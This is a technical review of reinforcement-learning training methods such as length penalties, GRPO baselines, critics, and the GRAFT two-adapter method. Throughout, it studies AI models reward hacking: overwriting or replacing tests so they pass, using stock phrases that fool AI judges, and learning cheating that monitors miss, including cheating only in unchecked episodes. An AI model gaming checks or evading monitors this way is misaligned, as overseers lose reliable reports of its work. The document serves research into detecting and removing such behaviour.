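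A policy trained with a length penalty can still raise its reward through other features that the reward model overvalues, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning at three strengths of a length penalty, with four random seeds each. The average response shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

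After training with a length penalty, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it had to answer in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the probability that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one dropped from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. A plausible reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models tend to favor confident wording.

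Rewarding brevity might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training runs, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on how easily the model gave in to users.

They also prove that an evaluator cannot determine from any score computed on a fixed evaluation set whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or gone too far, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. To prove this, they construct four cases with identical evaluation data but different starting policies, and optimising the corrected reward has a different outcome in each. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs to examine the trained policy's responses,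 including features that the correction did not target.

### Reweighting the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet avoid a length term by changing how much each preference pair counts. In September 2026 they applied this method, called patterning, to a reward model with 9 billion parameters:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, here on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench.
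3. For each pair, calculate how the two losses vary together. If versions that do better on the pair also do better on part of the benchmark, giving the pair more weight should improve that part.
4. Choose weights that should raise the loss on Easy comparisons, where the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one, and lower it on Hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer is.
5. Train a new reward model with these weights.

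The negative of the covariance in step 3 is called a susceptibility. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight. For these, the researchers swapped the labels, so the new model learned to prefer the response that people had rejected.

Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Weights based on length alone gave much worse results, so the method did more than penalise length. Weights calculated for this model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

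The largest side effect was on safety-related prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. In these comparisons the correct response is usually a full answer and the incorrect one a short refusal, so a preference for length had been giving the right result. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace much of the drop to a small group of pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal. An ablation confirmed this.

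The researchers then set separate targets for each subject area. The gain on Hard comparisons shrank to 10.2 points, but the drop on Easy ones shrank to 5.6, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the simpler target. The method uses RM-Bench losses to choose the weights, so the finer targets may have fitted that benchmark too closely. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so the measured drops there may slightly understate the real ones.

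## Value baselines in policy-gradient training

The training algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from the reward before updating the policy, whether the reward comes from people, a reward model or a checker. A baseline that does not depend on the policy's answer cannot change the training objective, because the average update is the same with or without it. A length term, by contrast, changes which answers score highest. However, subtracting a baseline can remove an error from the advantages, and some baselines do depend on the answer.

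### The policy gradient

Let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives that answer. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest. It equals

average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

over answers that the policy itself writes, where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. In practice, the algorithm samples a few answers and moves the parameters towards each one in proportion to its reward.

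Weighting each sample's gradient by its raw reward makes policy-gradient updates noisy. Suppose a policy has a single parameter and gives answers A and B equally often, and that raising the parameter makes A more likely. A gets a reward of 10 and B gets 11. Since ∇ log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, a sample of A contributes +5 to the update and a sample of B contributes −5.5. The average, −0.25, correctly favours B, but any single sample of A moves the parameter in the wrong direction, and by much more than the average. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so either sample contributes −0.25, which removes the noise without changing the average.

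The general proof takes two lines. If b is the same whichever answer the policy gives, the part of the update that comes from b averages

Σ π(y | x) × b × ∇ log π(y | x) = b × Σ ∇π(y | x)

= b × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first line holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π, and the second because probabilities always add up to 1. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the exact condition: b may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the answer.

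### Critics and group means

One common baseline comes from a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. The critic is often as large as the policy, and training it takes memory and computing time, so many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

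Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO step by step from the policy gradient. They point out that when only the finished answer earns a reward, every token in it gets the same advantage. If a program passes because one line tampers with the test, training reinforces that line as much as the rest of the program.

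A group mean includes the answer's own reward, so strictly it breaks the independence condition. Han and Hu show that this does no harm. For a group of G answers,

reward − mean of all = (G − 1)/G × (reward − mean of the others)

and the mean of the others does satisfy the condition. With eight answers, the update is 7/8 of its proper size, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for.

### Errors that cancel out

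Suppose a policy answers a programming prompt eight times, and each time it overwrites the test file so that the test passes. All eight rewards are 1, so subtracting their mean as the baseline makes every advantage 0. These advantages don't discourage the exploit, and they would be the same if all eight answers had solved the problem legitimately.

If every answer the policy might give earns 1, the average gradient is zero even without a baseline, because no change to the policy could raise the proxy reward. The harm happens earlier, when only one of the eight answers uses the exploit and the other seven are honest attempts that fail. The exploit then has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has −0.125, so training reinforces the exploit until every answer uses it and the updates from this prompt stop. On a chart of mean reward, this looks the same as if the model had mastered the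 task.

Engineers often treat a prompt as finished once all its sampled answers pass. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) samples more answers to a prompt when every answer in the first small group fails, but leaves the group out of the update when every answer passes. This saves computing time, but it also excludes prompts where every answer passes by exploiting the reward.

Any other error shared by all answers to a prompt cancels in the same way. The prompt offsets of reward models cancel too. If a lenient grader scores each answer 0.3 too high, the group mean also rises by 0.3, so the advantages stay the same and show no sign of the error. However, the mean reward that engineers monitor is still 0.3 too high.

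### How a critic passes on an error

A critic can do more than supply a baseline. To judge a single step, an algorithm can use the critic's prediction for the next state instead of waiting for the final reward. The advantage of the step is then roughly

immediate reward + value of the next state − value of the current state

Subtracting the value of the current state does not change the expected policy gradient, as proved above, but adding the value of the next state can, because the action determines which state comes next.

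Suppose an agent replaces a test file. The step receives no immediate reward, and the critic assigns a value of 0 to the state before it. But the critic assigns a value of +2 to the state after it, because a faulty checker previously rewarded runs in which the file had been replaced. The step therefore gets an advantage of 0 + 2 − 0 = +2.

Now suppose engineers have already fixed the checker, and the run ends one step later with a reward of 0. The advantage for that last step is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. The two advantages add up to zero, but they apply to different actions, so training reinforces the tampering and discourages whatever the agent did next, until the critic has learned from the corrected rewards.

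How much the error affects the advantage estimate depends on λ, a setting in generalized advantage estimation, which is a standard method that blends predictions with actual rewards. In this example, the estimated advantage of replacing the file is 2(1 − λ), which is 2 when λ is 0, 0.1 when λ is 0.95, and 0 when λ is 1. When λ is 1, the algorithm uses the actual final reward, and the critic serves only as a baseline.

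### Wrong answers with positive advantages

Using the group mean as a baseline can look perverse when every answer is wrong, because some wrong answers can still get a positive advantage. Suppose a task gives partial credit, with negative rewards for wrong answers, and four answers earn −3, −3, −3 and −1. The mean is −2.5, so the last answer has an advantage of +1.5. In *The Peril of Preference*, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) examined an early batch of GRPO training with 64 prompts and eight answers to each. They found that 18% of the answers were wrong but had a positive advantage.

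Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO) sets its baseline to the group mean or the lowest reward of an acceptable answer, whichever is higher. If acceptable answers start at 0, four answers with rewards of −3, −3, −3 and −1 have advantages equal to their rewards, so no wrong answer gets a positive advantage.

This changes less than it seems to. Probabilities add up to 1, so pushing hard against the −3 answers and gently against the −1 answer still makes the −1 answer more likely. Take a one-parameter policy that gives a −3 answer 75% of the time and a −1 answer otherwise. The average push towards the −1 answer is 0.375 whether the baseline is −2.5 or 0, consistent with the proof. Individual updates do differ. When every sampled answer has a negative advantage, the update can raise the probability of answers the policy did not sample, which may help it explore. Near the threshold,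 the average update changes too, because an answer's own reward can determine which of the two baselines applies.

Garg and Venkatesh trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. They trained it on either programming or mathematics and tested it on both. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
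|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other, though the difference in the last row is negligible. It does not protect against exploits, because its threshold applies to the proxy reward and a successful exploit scores above that threshold. Gradient routing, which Ward and colleagues used to collect cheating in a removable adapter, also changes the baseline, but for a different purpose.

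### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This does change the objective, so training no longer maximises the average success rate. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the division multiplies that prompt's gradient by about 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time as on one that it solves half the time.

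This can be useful if a rare success comes from good reasoning. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, worry about rare successes that come from luck. If right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, the advantage of a right answer is

√(number of wrong answers / number of right answers)

A single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the ratio would be 1.88 to 1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gets four of 16 answers right on average, so a group with only one right answer is no evidence of reasoning. The lucky guess still gets nearly four times the weight of a right answer in the evenly split group. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious". The first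 answer in a group that uses an exploit gets a large weight for the same reason.

Guessing can matter even in mathematics. About 56% of the problems in a common training set of 7,500 have short answers from a limited range, and a model that always answered "2" would get 2.7% right.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same advantage and scales the advantages of the wrong ones so that the two sides cancel. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. The gains were mostly on tests with few possible answers, as the explanation predicts. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT questions but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, where answers are open-ended. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain shrank to one percentage point. DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, reached 36.3%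 on the smaller model. The researchers have not yet measured whether reasoning itself improved.

### Random errors in the checker

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study a checker that makes random mistakes. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. If the policy's true success rate is p, the average observed reward is

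ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × p

The baseline removes the constant ρ⁺. The factor in brackets remains and shrinks the gradient, so with ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3 it is half the size it should be. Its direction is still right, but a penalty for diverging from the reference model now has twice the relative weight, so the policy settles at a lower success rate.

If the error rates are known, one can subtract ρ⁺ from each reward and divide it by the shrinking factor. In standard GRPO this has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the errors. The simple correction is enough for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

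The error rates of two reward models were estimated on a fifth of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the reward models were then used to train small language models. The largest gain was for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. It was trained with Dr. GRPO and a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

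That gain should be interpreted cautiously, because the group mean cancels the subtraction of ρ⁺, so here the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1.7. An engineer could get the same update without estimating anything, by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for straying from the reference model. The results also seem to vary a good deal between runs. In standard GRPO, correcting the rewards without changing the divisor should make no difference, yet with one reward model this version scored 72.8% and the uncorrected one 76.5%. El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra implies that the two versions are equivalent, but they interpret the drop as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary.

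The assumption that mistakes are random matters more for reward hacking. El Mansouri and colleagues note that a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step" can cause an AI judge to accept a wrong answer. A checker might accept only 2% of wrong answers overall but every one that contains a certain phrase. The policy can learn to use the phrase, and multiplying the advantages by 1.7 would reinforce that behavior faster.

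### Separate baselines for different strategies

Some answers to a prompt may follow a better strategy than others. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, had a model propose strategies for each mathematics problem, chose four, and sampled eight answers with each. They then gave each strategy its own baseline:

mean of all 32 answers + λ × (mean for the strategy − mean of all 32)

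This λ is unrelated to the one for critics. Suppose the mean reward is 0.375 overall and 0.75 for the best strategy. With λ = 0.3, the baseline for the best strategy is about 0.49, and answers are compared more with others that use the same strategy. With λ = −0.3, the baseline is about 0.26, and answers that use a successful strategy get extra credit.

On four competition benchmarks, the share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved at least once in 16 attempts was on average 3.8 percentage points higher with λ = −0.3, and 1.3 points higher with λ = 0.3, than with λ = 0 and the same sampling. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the offsets among the strategies, results fell below those for λ = 0 on all four benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO without strategies also beat λ = 0, so λ = −0.3 beat ordinary GRPO by only about 1.7 points.

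It is not obvious why the offsets should matter. The strategy is fixed before the model writes its answer, so the offset depends on the answer only through the small contribution of the answer's own reward. The proof therefore implies that the offset should hardly change the average update. It can still change the noise in the update, and it interacts with the division by the standard deviation.

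Clipping is another possible route. Training often reuses answers from a slightly older copy of the policy and weights each answer by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it. The proof still holds with exact weights, but engineers usually limit the weights to keep training stable, and Han and Hu show that a constant added to all rewards can then change the gradient.

Suppose the older copy gave answer A 20% of the time and B 80%, while the current policy gives each half the time. The exact weights are 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B. If a cap reduces the first weight to 2, adding 1 to both rewards pushes the policy away from A, even though the two answers are still equally good. Subtracting the group mean solves this problem when the weights apply to whole answers, but some bias generally remains when they apply to single tokens, as in the usual form of GRPO.

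### A critic used as a reward

In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues turned a critic from a baseline into the reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems together with a critic, which learned from about 563,000 attempts marked by a checker. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy, using the critic's score for each finished or cut-off answer as the only reward.

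Given a right and a wrong answer from the trained policy, the critic scored the right one higher 96% of the time, partly because its scores also reflected how hard each problem was. But among answers to the same problem that were all right or all wrong, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43. This length bias did no visible harm when the critic was used as a baseline. Li and colleagues describe such a bias as "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". In an early run that used the critic's raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points.

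The researchers then tried adding four versions of a correction term that depended on an answer's length. They measured each version's strength by comparing how much the correction varied within a group of eight answers to the typical score gap between right and wrong answers. The accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition.

| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
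|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Accuracy was 21.2% at the start, and ordinary training with the checker raised it to at most 25.0%. The policy learned to write shorter answers without a correction and longer answers with the strongest one. No version made a large gain and kept it. The strongest correction reached the highest accuracy in the study but then had the lowest final accuracy in the table.

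A correction can remove a length trend on average but leave opposite trends within different kinds of answers. After a similar correction, scores still fell with length among correct answers (correlation −0.26) and rose with length among incorrect ones (+0.22).

The usual training metrics did not reveal the decline. In the run with the strongest correction, the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true share of right answers throughout. Accuracy on test problems fell, but the researchers could not tell why from accuracy alone. When they read samples of the answers, they found that the model was stating its result about 68 times per answer, up from fewer than two at the start.

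The solution was to give an answer a reward of 1 if its corrected score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Above the threshold, changing an answer's length earns no extra reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps, answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. After 300 steps, one of these models averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training with the checker and 40.0% at the start.

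The threshold did not stop the reward from drifting. At first, the critic rewarded 0.5 to 1 percentage point more of the answers than the checker would have accepted. By step 300, the gap had grown to about 5 points, because the policy had moved towards wrong answers that the critic scored highly.

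## Adapters that take up unwanted behaviour

An adapter corrects the model itself, unlike slack variables, offsets and baselines, which correct the numbers that training uses. Because the original network stays frozen, everything the model learns from then on goes into the adapter, including reward hacking if the reward is flawed. This could be an advantage because engineers can delete an adapter, but they first have to get the hacking and the useful skills into separate adapters.

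### Low-rank and parallel adapters

The best-known adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that multiply a layer's input x. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx

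A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is small. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, A and B together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training changes B.

Engineers can add BA to W₀ to make the finished model run faster, and subtract it later if they have kept a copy. Someone who receives only the merged matrix cannot separate W₀ from BA, just as one could not separate θ from b using the data in the θ + b example.

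A parallel adapter, a design that *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes, is a small branch beside an existing layer. It receives the same input as the layer, and the model adds the two outputs. In the notation of *PEFT A2Z* (2025),

h_out = h_main + α × h_parallel

where α sets how strongly the adapter counts. If the branch has its own neurons, it can detect patterns in the input that the frozen layer does not.

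### Why skill and hacking end up together

Even a small adapter has enough capacity to learn both useful skills and reward hacking. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, the documentation for the AI company's training service, LoRA performs as well as training all parameters in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, because reinforcement learning needs very little capacity.

A correct program and one that passes because the model replaced the test earn the same reward, and training on either one changes the same adapter matrices, A and B. Training adds up thousands of these changes, and no weight in the finished adapter encodes only the cheating. Deleting the adapter removes the programming skill along with the cheating, and scaling it down weakens both.

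A second adapter can keep unwanted behaviour separate only if engineers control which answers change which adapter. Two adapters trained on the same answers can both learn a mix of wanted and unwanted behaviour.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking or weakening parts of the gradient from a training example, so that the example changes only the parameters the engineers have chosen for it. The example still passes through the whole network.

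In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, sent most of the learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted them after training. A little further training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. The final model was worse than an ordinary model at predicting forest stories, with a loss of 1.91 compared with 1.47. Its loss on other stories was only slightly higher, at 1.67 compared with 1.59.

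Routing can affect more than the examples engineers select. In another model, the researchers routed only what it learned from the word "California" to one internal dimension. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. If reward hacking behaved the same way, routing the cheating that a monitor detects might also capture some that it misses.

An experiment in a simple grid game gave early support for this idea. An agent could walk to a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or to a ghost, which they did not. The researchers could check where it went in only some episodes, and the agent could see in advance whether they would check. An agent penalized for reaching the ghost in checked episodes learned to go there in unchecked episodes when the ghost was closer. The researchers trained another agent with gradient routing, then switched off the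 part of its network responsible for going to the ghost. Checking 4% of episodes was enough for this agent to reach the diamond 70% of the time in unchecked episodes where the ghost was closer.

Anthropic has since extended gradient routing to the pretraining of larger models with removable modules, but reward hacking usually arises later, during reinforcement learning.

### How GRAFT works

The two-adapter method that Ward and colleagues published in October 2026 applies this idea to language models that have already been through pretraining. It is called GRAFT, for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, and its full procedure is as follows:

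1. Attach two parallel adapters of the same size to every layer of a frozen model. The "retain" adapter will stay in the finished model, and the "forget" adapter will not.
2. Let the model answer prompts with both adapters switched on, and score the answers with the flawed reward.
3. Run a monitor that flags some of the cheating but misses the rest.
4. Use unflagged answers to update both adapters. Use flagged answers to update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
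5. In between, train the model on separate tasks with only the retain adapter switched on. These are called anchor updates.
6. Delete the forget adapter after training.

Under GRAFT, the monitor never changes the reward, so detected and undetected cheating earn the same reward and the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. A penalty for detected cheating would leave undetected cheating with a higher reward, so training can teach the model to evade the monitor.

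The double strength in step 4 keeps the monitor from acting as a mild penalty on detected cheating. Without it, a flagged answer would have roughly half the effect on the model's behaviour, because it updates one adapter instead of two. The model would then learn detected cheating more slowly than undetected cheating.

GRAFT also changes the baseline from the usual group mean to the mean reward of the unflagged answers. Suppose four of eight answers are flagged cheats that each earn a reward of 1, and of the other four, one is correct and earns 1 while three earn 0. With the group mean of 0.625 as the baseline, the unflagged answers have advantages of 0.375, −0.625, −0.625 and −0.625, which add up to −1.5. On balance, the retain adapter would learn to make unflagged answers less likely, which would make the flagged cheats more likely because probabilities add up to 1. With the unflagged mean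 of 0.25 as the baseline, the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero.

The anchor updates are needed because the model would otherwise train only with both adapters on, although it will be deployed with only one. Ideally, the anchor tasks resemble the main task but offer no opportunity to cheat.

Undetected cheating is still a weak point in this design. Because it earns a high reward and nobody has flagged it, it also updates the retain adapter. Whether GRAFT works depends on how much the retain adapter learns from this cheating.

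### The arithmetic task

In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had to combine a list of numbers into a target number, using each exactly once, and return both its solution and the program that tested it. The environment gave full reward if the solution passed the returned test. The model could cheat in several ways. The monitor detected every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating.

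Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that included some cheating, so that it would discover the hacks more reliably. The table shows how often it cheated in any way before and after further training.

| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| After training with a reward penalty | about 26% |
| After training two adapters without routing and deleting one | about 22% |
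| After GRAFT | 1.6% |

With a reward penalty, the model completely stopped replacing the test, but it learned a different kind of cheating that the monitor could not detect. The size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues also checked which of the models trained by other methods a developer would have chosen. They ranked the models by proxy reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating, both of which a developer could observe. The top-ranked model had been trained with a penalty, and it cheated on 28% of attempts. The monitor's verdicts were both a training signal and a headline metric, so the metric could not reveal what the training had missed.

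The comparison without routing shows that deleting half of the new parameters is not enough to remove the cheating. The model trained without routing solved about as many problems as GRAFT's when cheating was impossible, but its remaining adapter still contained much of the cheating. GRAFT's model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, so it had kept useful skill. The GRAFT result is an average of eight runs, and the other trained models' results are averages of three.

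The forget adapter had learned a more general tendency to cheat. When the researchers switched both adapters on and gave the model programming problems from a different collection, it cheated on 39.6% of attempts, up from 11.5% before training, mostly in a way that the arithmetic task did not allow. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. However, this tendency depended on the wording and format of the prompt. In four of five further variations, the cheating rate with both adapters on stayed within about two percentage points of its level before training.

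### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues next trained a much smaller model (135 million parameters) on six artificial tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and on some questions it earned extra reward for adding emphatic filler words. The monitor detected most, but not all, of these words. In every task, cheating was possible on only half of the prompts.

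Good anchor tasks were hard to find for such a small model, so the anchor updates used the same prompts and penalised flagged answers. This version of GRAFT therefore exposes the retain adapter to some pressure to evade the monitor, though much less than an ordinary penalty does.

Penalising flagged answers, or leaving them out of training, almost eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the models continued to cheat in ways it missed. GRAFT left less cheating than any other method, and the models still improved at their tasks. With both adapters on, the GRAFT models cheated freely but had not learned to favour the forms that the monitor missed.

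In another test, the monitor flagged only a random fraction of the cheating it could detect. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with a penalty even when that fraction was 10%, and GRAFT often still reduced cheating significantly. But its models were also often worse at the task.

### Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model

In the largest test, which used no reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts by frontier models at multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating ones. They reserved only the labelled recordings for the forget adapter, so about 44% of the remaining data still contained cheating.

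They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to look for loopholes. With this prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained only on honest recordings each cheated on about 30% of tasks. A model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest recordings did.

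Surprisingly, GRAFT beat training on perfectly clean data. One possible reason is that clean data only avoids teaching the model to cheat, while GRAFT may also have moved some of the original model's tendency to cheat into the part the researchers deleted. The researchers caution that refusing a user's request to hunt for loopholes is not always desirable. A security tester, for instance, might have good reasons to ask.

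Without the special prompt, the test hardly distinguished the methods. Most cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the model without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run, and even if another run behaved the same way, zero cases of cheating in 99 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The labelled recordings were a random sample of the cheating, so this experiment did not test a monitor that always misses the same kind of cheating.

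### Three possible explanations

The retain adapter learns little from undetected cheating, even though the reward reinforces it. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations, and more than one may be right.

The model may simply produce less undetected cheating. Once it earns full reward by cheating in a way that the monitor detects, finding another way to cheat would not increase its reward. The researchers call this preempting exploration. This explanation fits the arithmetic task, where the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common. It cannot explain the 32-billion-parameter test, because the training data for that test was fixed in advance. It also cannot explain the toy environments where the model produced undetected cheating throughout training.

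Inoculation would make each update smaller, because an example of cheating changes the model less if the forget adapter has already made cheating likely. Suppose a model chooses between cheating and working honestly. When it is trained to imitate an example of cheating, the strength of the update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of cheating. If the forget adapter raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the retain adapter has little left to learn.

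Absorption, in these researchers' narrower sense, would change how an update divides between the adapters. Suppose each adapter has a neuron that responds to opportunities for cheating, followed by a weight that sets how much the neuron affects the output. In ordinary gradient descent, the weight changes in proportion to the neuron's response. If the response is 1 in the forget adapter and 0.1 in the retain adapter, the forget adapter's weight changes ten times as much. Its effect on the output changes a hundred times as much, because the output depends on the response multiplied by the weight. Most of the learning from undetected cheating would then go into the forget adapter, strengthening the cheating behaviour there and making the next update even more lopsided.

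Ward and colleagues found that GRAFT separated the behaviours less well with LoRA than with parallel adapters, and they suspect that a weaker form of this mechanism is the reason. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add to the same matrix. If each could take any form, they would receive identical updates from every unflagged answer, whatever they had learned before, as θ and b did in the earlier example. Parallel adapters have separate neurons, so what they have already learned affects what they learn next.

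#### The evidence for absorption

The best evidence for absorption comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small language models from scratch on stories in English and Spanish, reserved some parameters for Spanish, and deleted those parameters afterwards. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This share was lower in larger models, although the largest one tested was still tiny by current standards.

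The researchers also measured the updates directly. With routing switched off, Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, relative to their size, as absorption predicts. However, the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which fits poorly with how little Spanish they seemed to learn. The researchers suggest that an update's direction matters as well as its size.

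Ward and colleagues looked for this kind of separation in their toy environments and did not find a strong one. They say their evidence for absorption is weak. GRAFT beat a method that keeps the adapter carrying the cheating fixed, which suggests that inoculation is not the whole explanation. But that comparison comes from the single-run test with the 32-billion-parameter model, and the two methods differ in several ways.

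The two sets of findings may be compatible. Spanish and English share few words, so a network can easily process them separately, whereas an honest and a dishonest program may be almost identical. The unlabelled Spanish was also a random sample, while the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments consistently missed particular kinds of cheating.

### Where GRAFT fails

Unflagged answers update both adapters, and most honest work is unflagged. Some of the useful skill therefore goes into the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is deleted. This may be why GRAFT often did worse at the main task than a reward penalty. Anchor updates help prevent this loss, but their effect varies. Leaving them out made no significant difference in the arithmetic task, but in the toy environments, performance fell almost to zero in two cases and below that of the untrained model in a third.

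Sometimes the model has no useful skill to keep. In a harder version of a number-sorting task, the model could not easily tell when cheating would be rewarded, so it learned to cheat on every prompt. It then produced no correct answers for training to reinforce. GRAFT could not help because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better.

GRAFT can also fail to remove the cheating. It relies on the forget adapter generalising from detected cheating to undetected cheating. In an addition task, the researchers swapped which kind of cheating the monitor detected and which it missed, and the finished model then cheated about 60% of the time. In two other toy environments, a similar swap made little difference. A developer could not easily predict which case applies, because that would require knowing what the monitor misses.

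Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which reward penalties were known to fail, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple programmed monitors, but developers might prefer AI judges, which make less predictable mistakes. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. This seems sensible where one monitor is much harder to fool than the rest.

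### Supplying the unwanted behaviour from outside

GRAFT resembles an older group of methods that deliberately bring out unwanted behaviour during training and remove its cause afterwards. In inoculation prompting, engineers add an instruction such as "cheat if you can" to the training prompts. When the model cheats, it is following the instruction, so training is less likely to make cheating a general habit. Engineers remove the instruction before releasing the model to users. Preventative steering does the same with a fixed vector, which engineers add to the network's activations to push it towards the unwanted behaviour.

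In the arithmetic task, both methods reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. But when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both cheating and problem-solving. It is also much simpler. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from production training in which inoculation prompting reduced by 75 to 90% the broader misbehaviour that followed from reward hacking.

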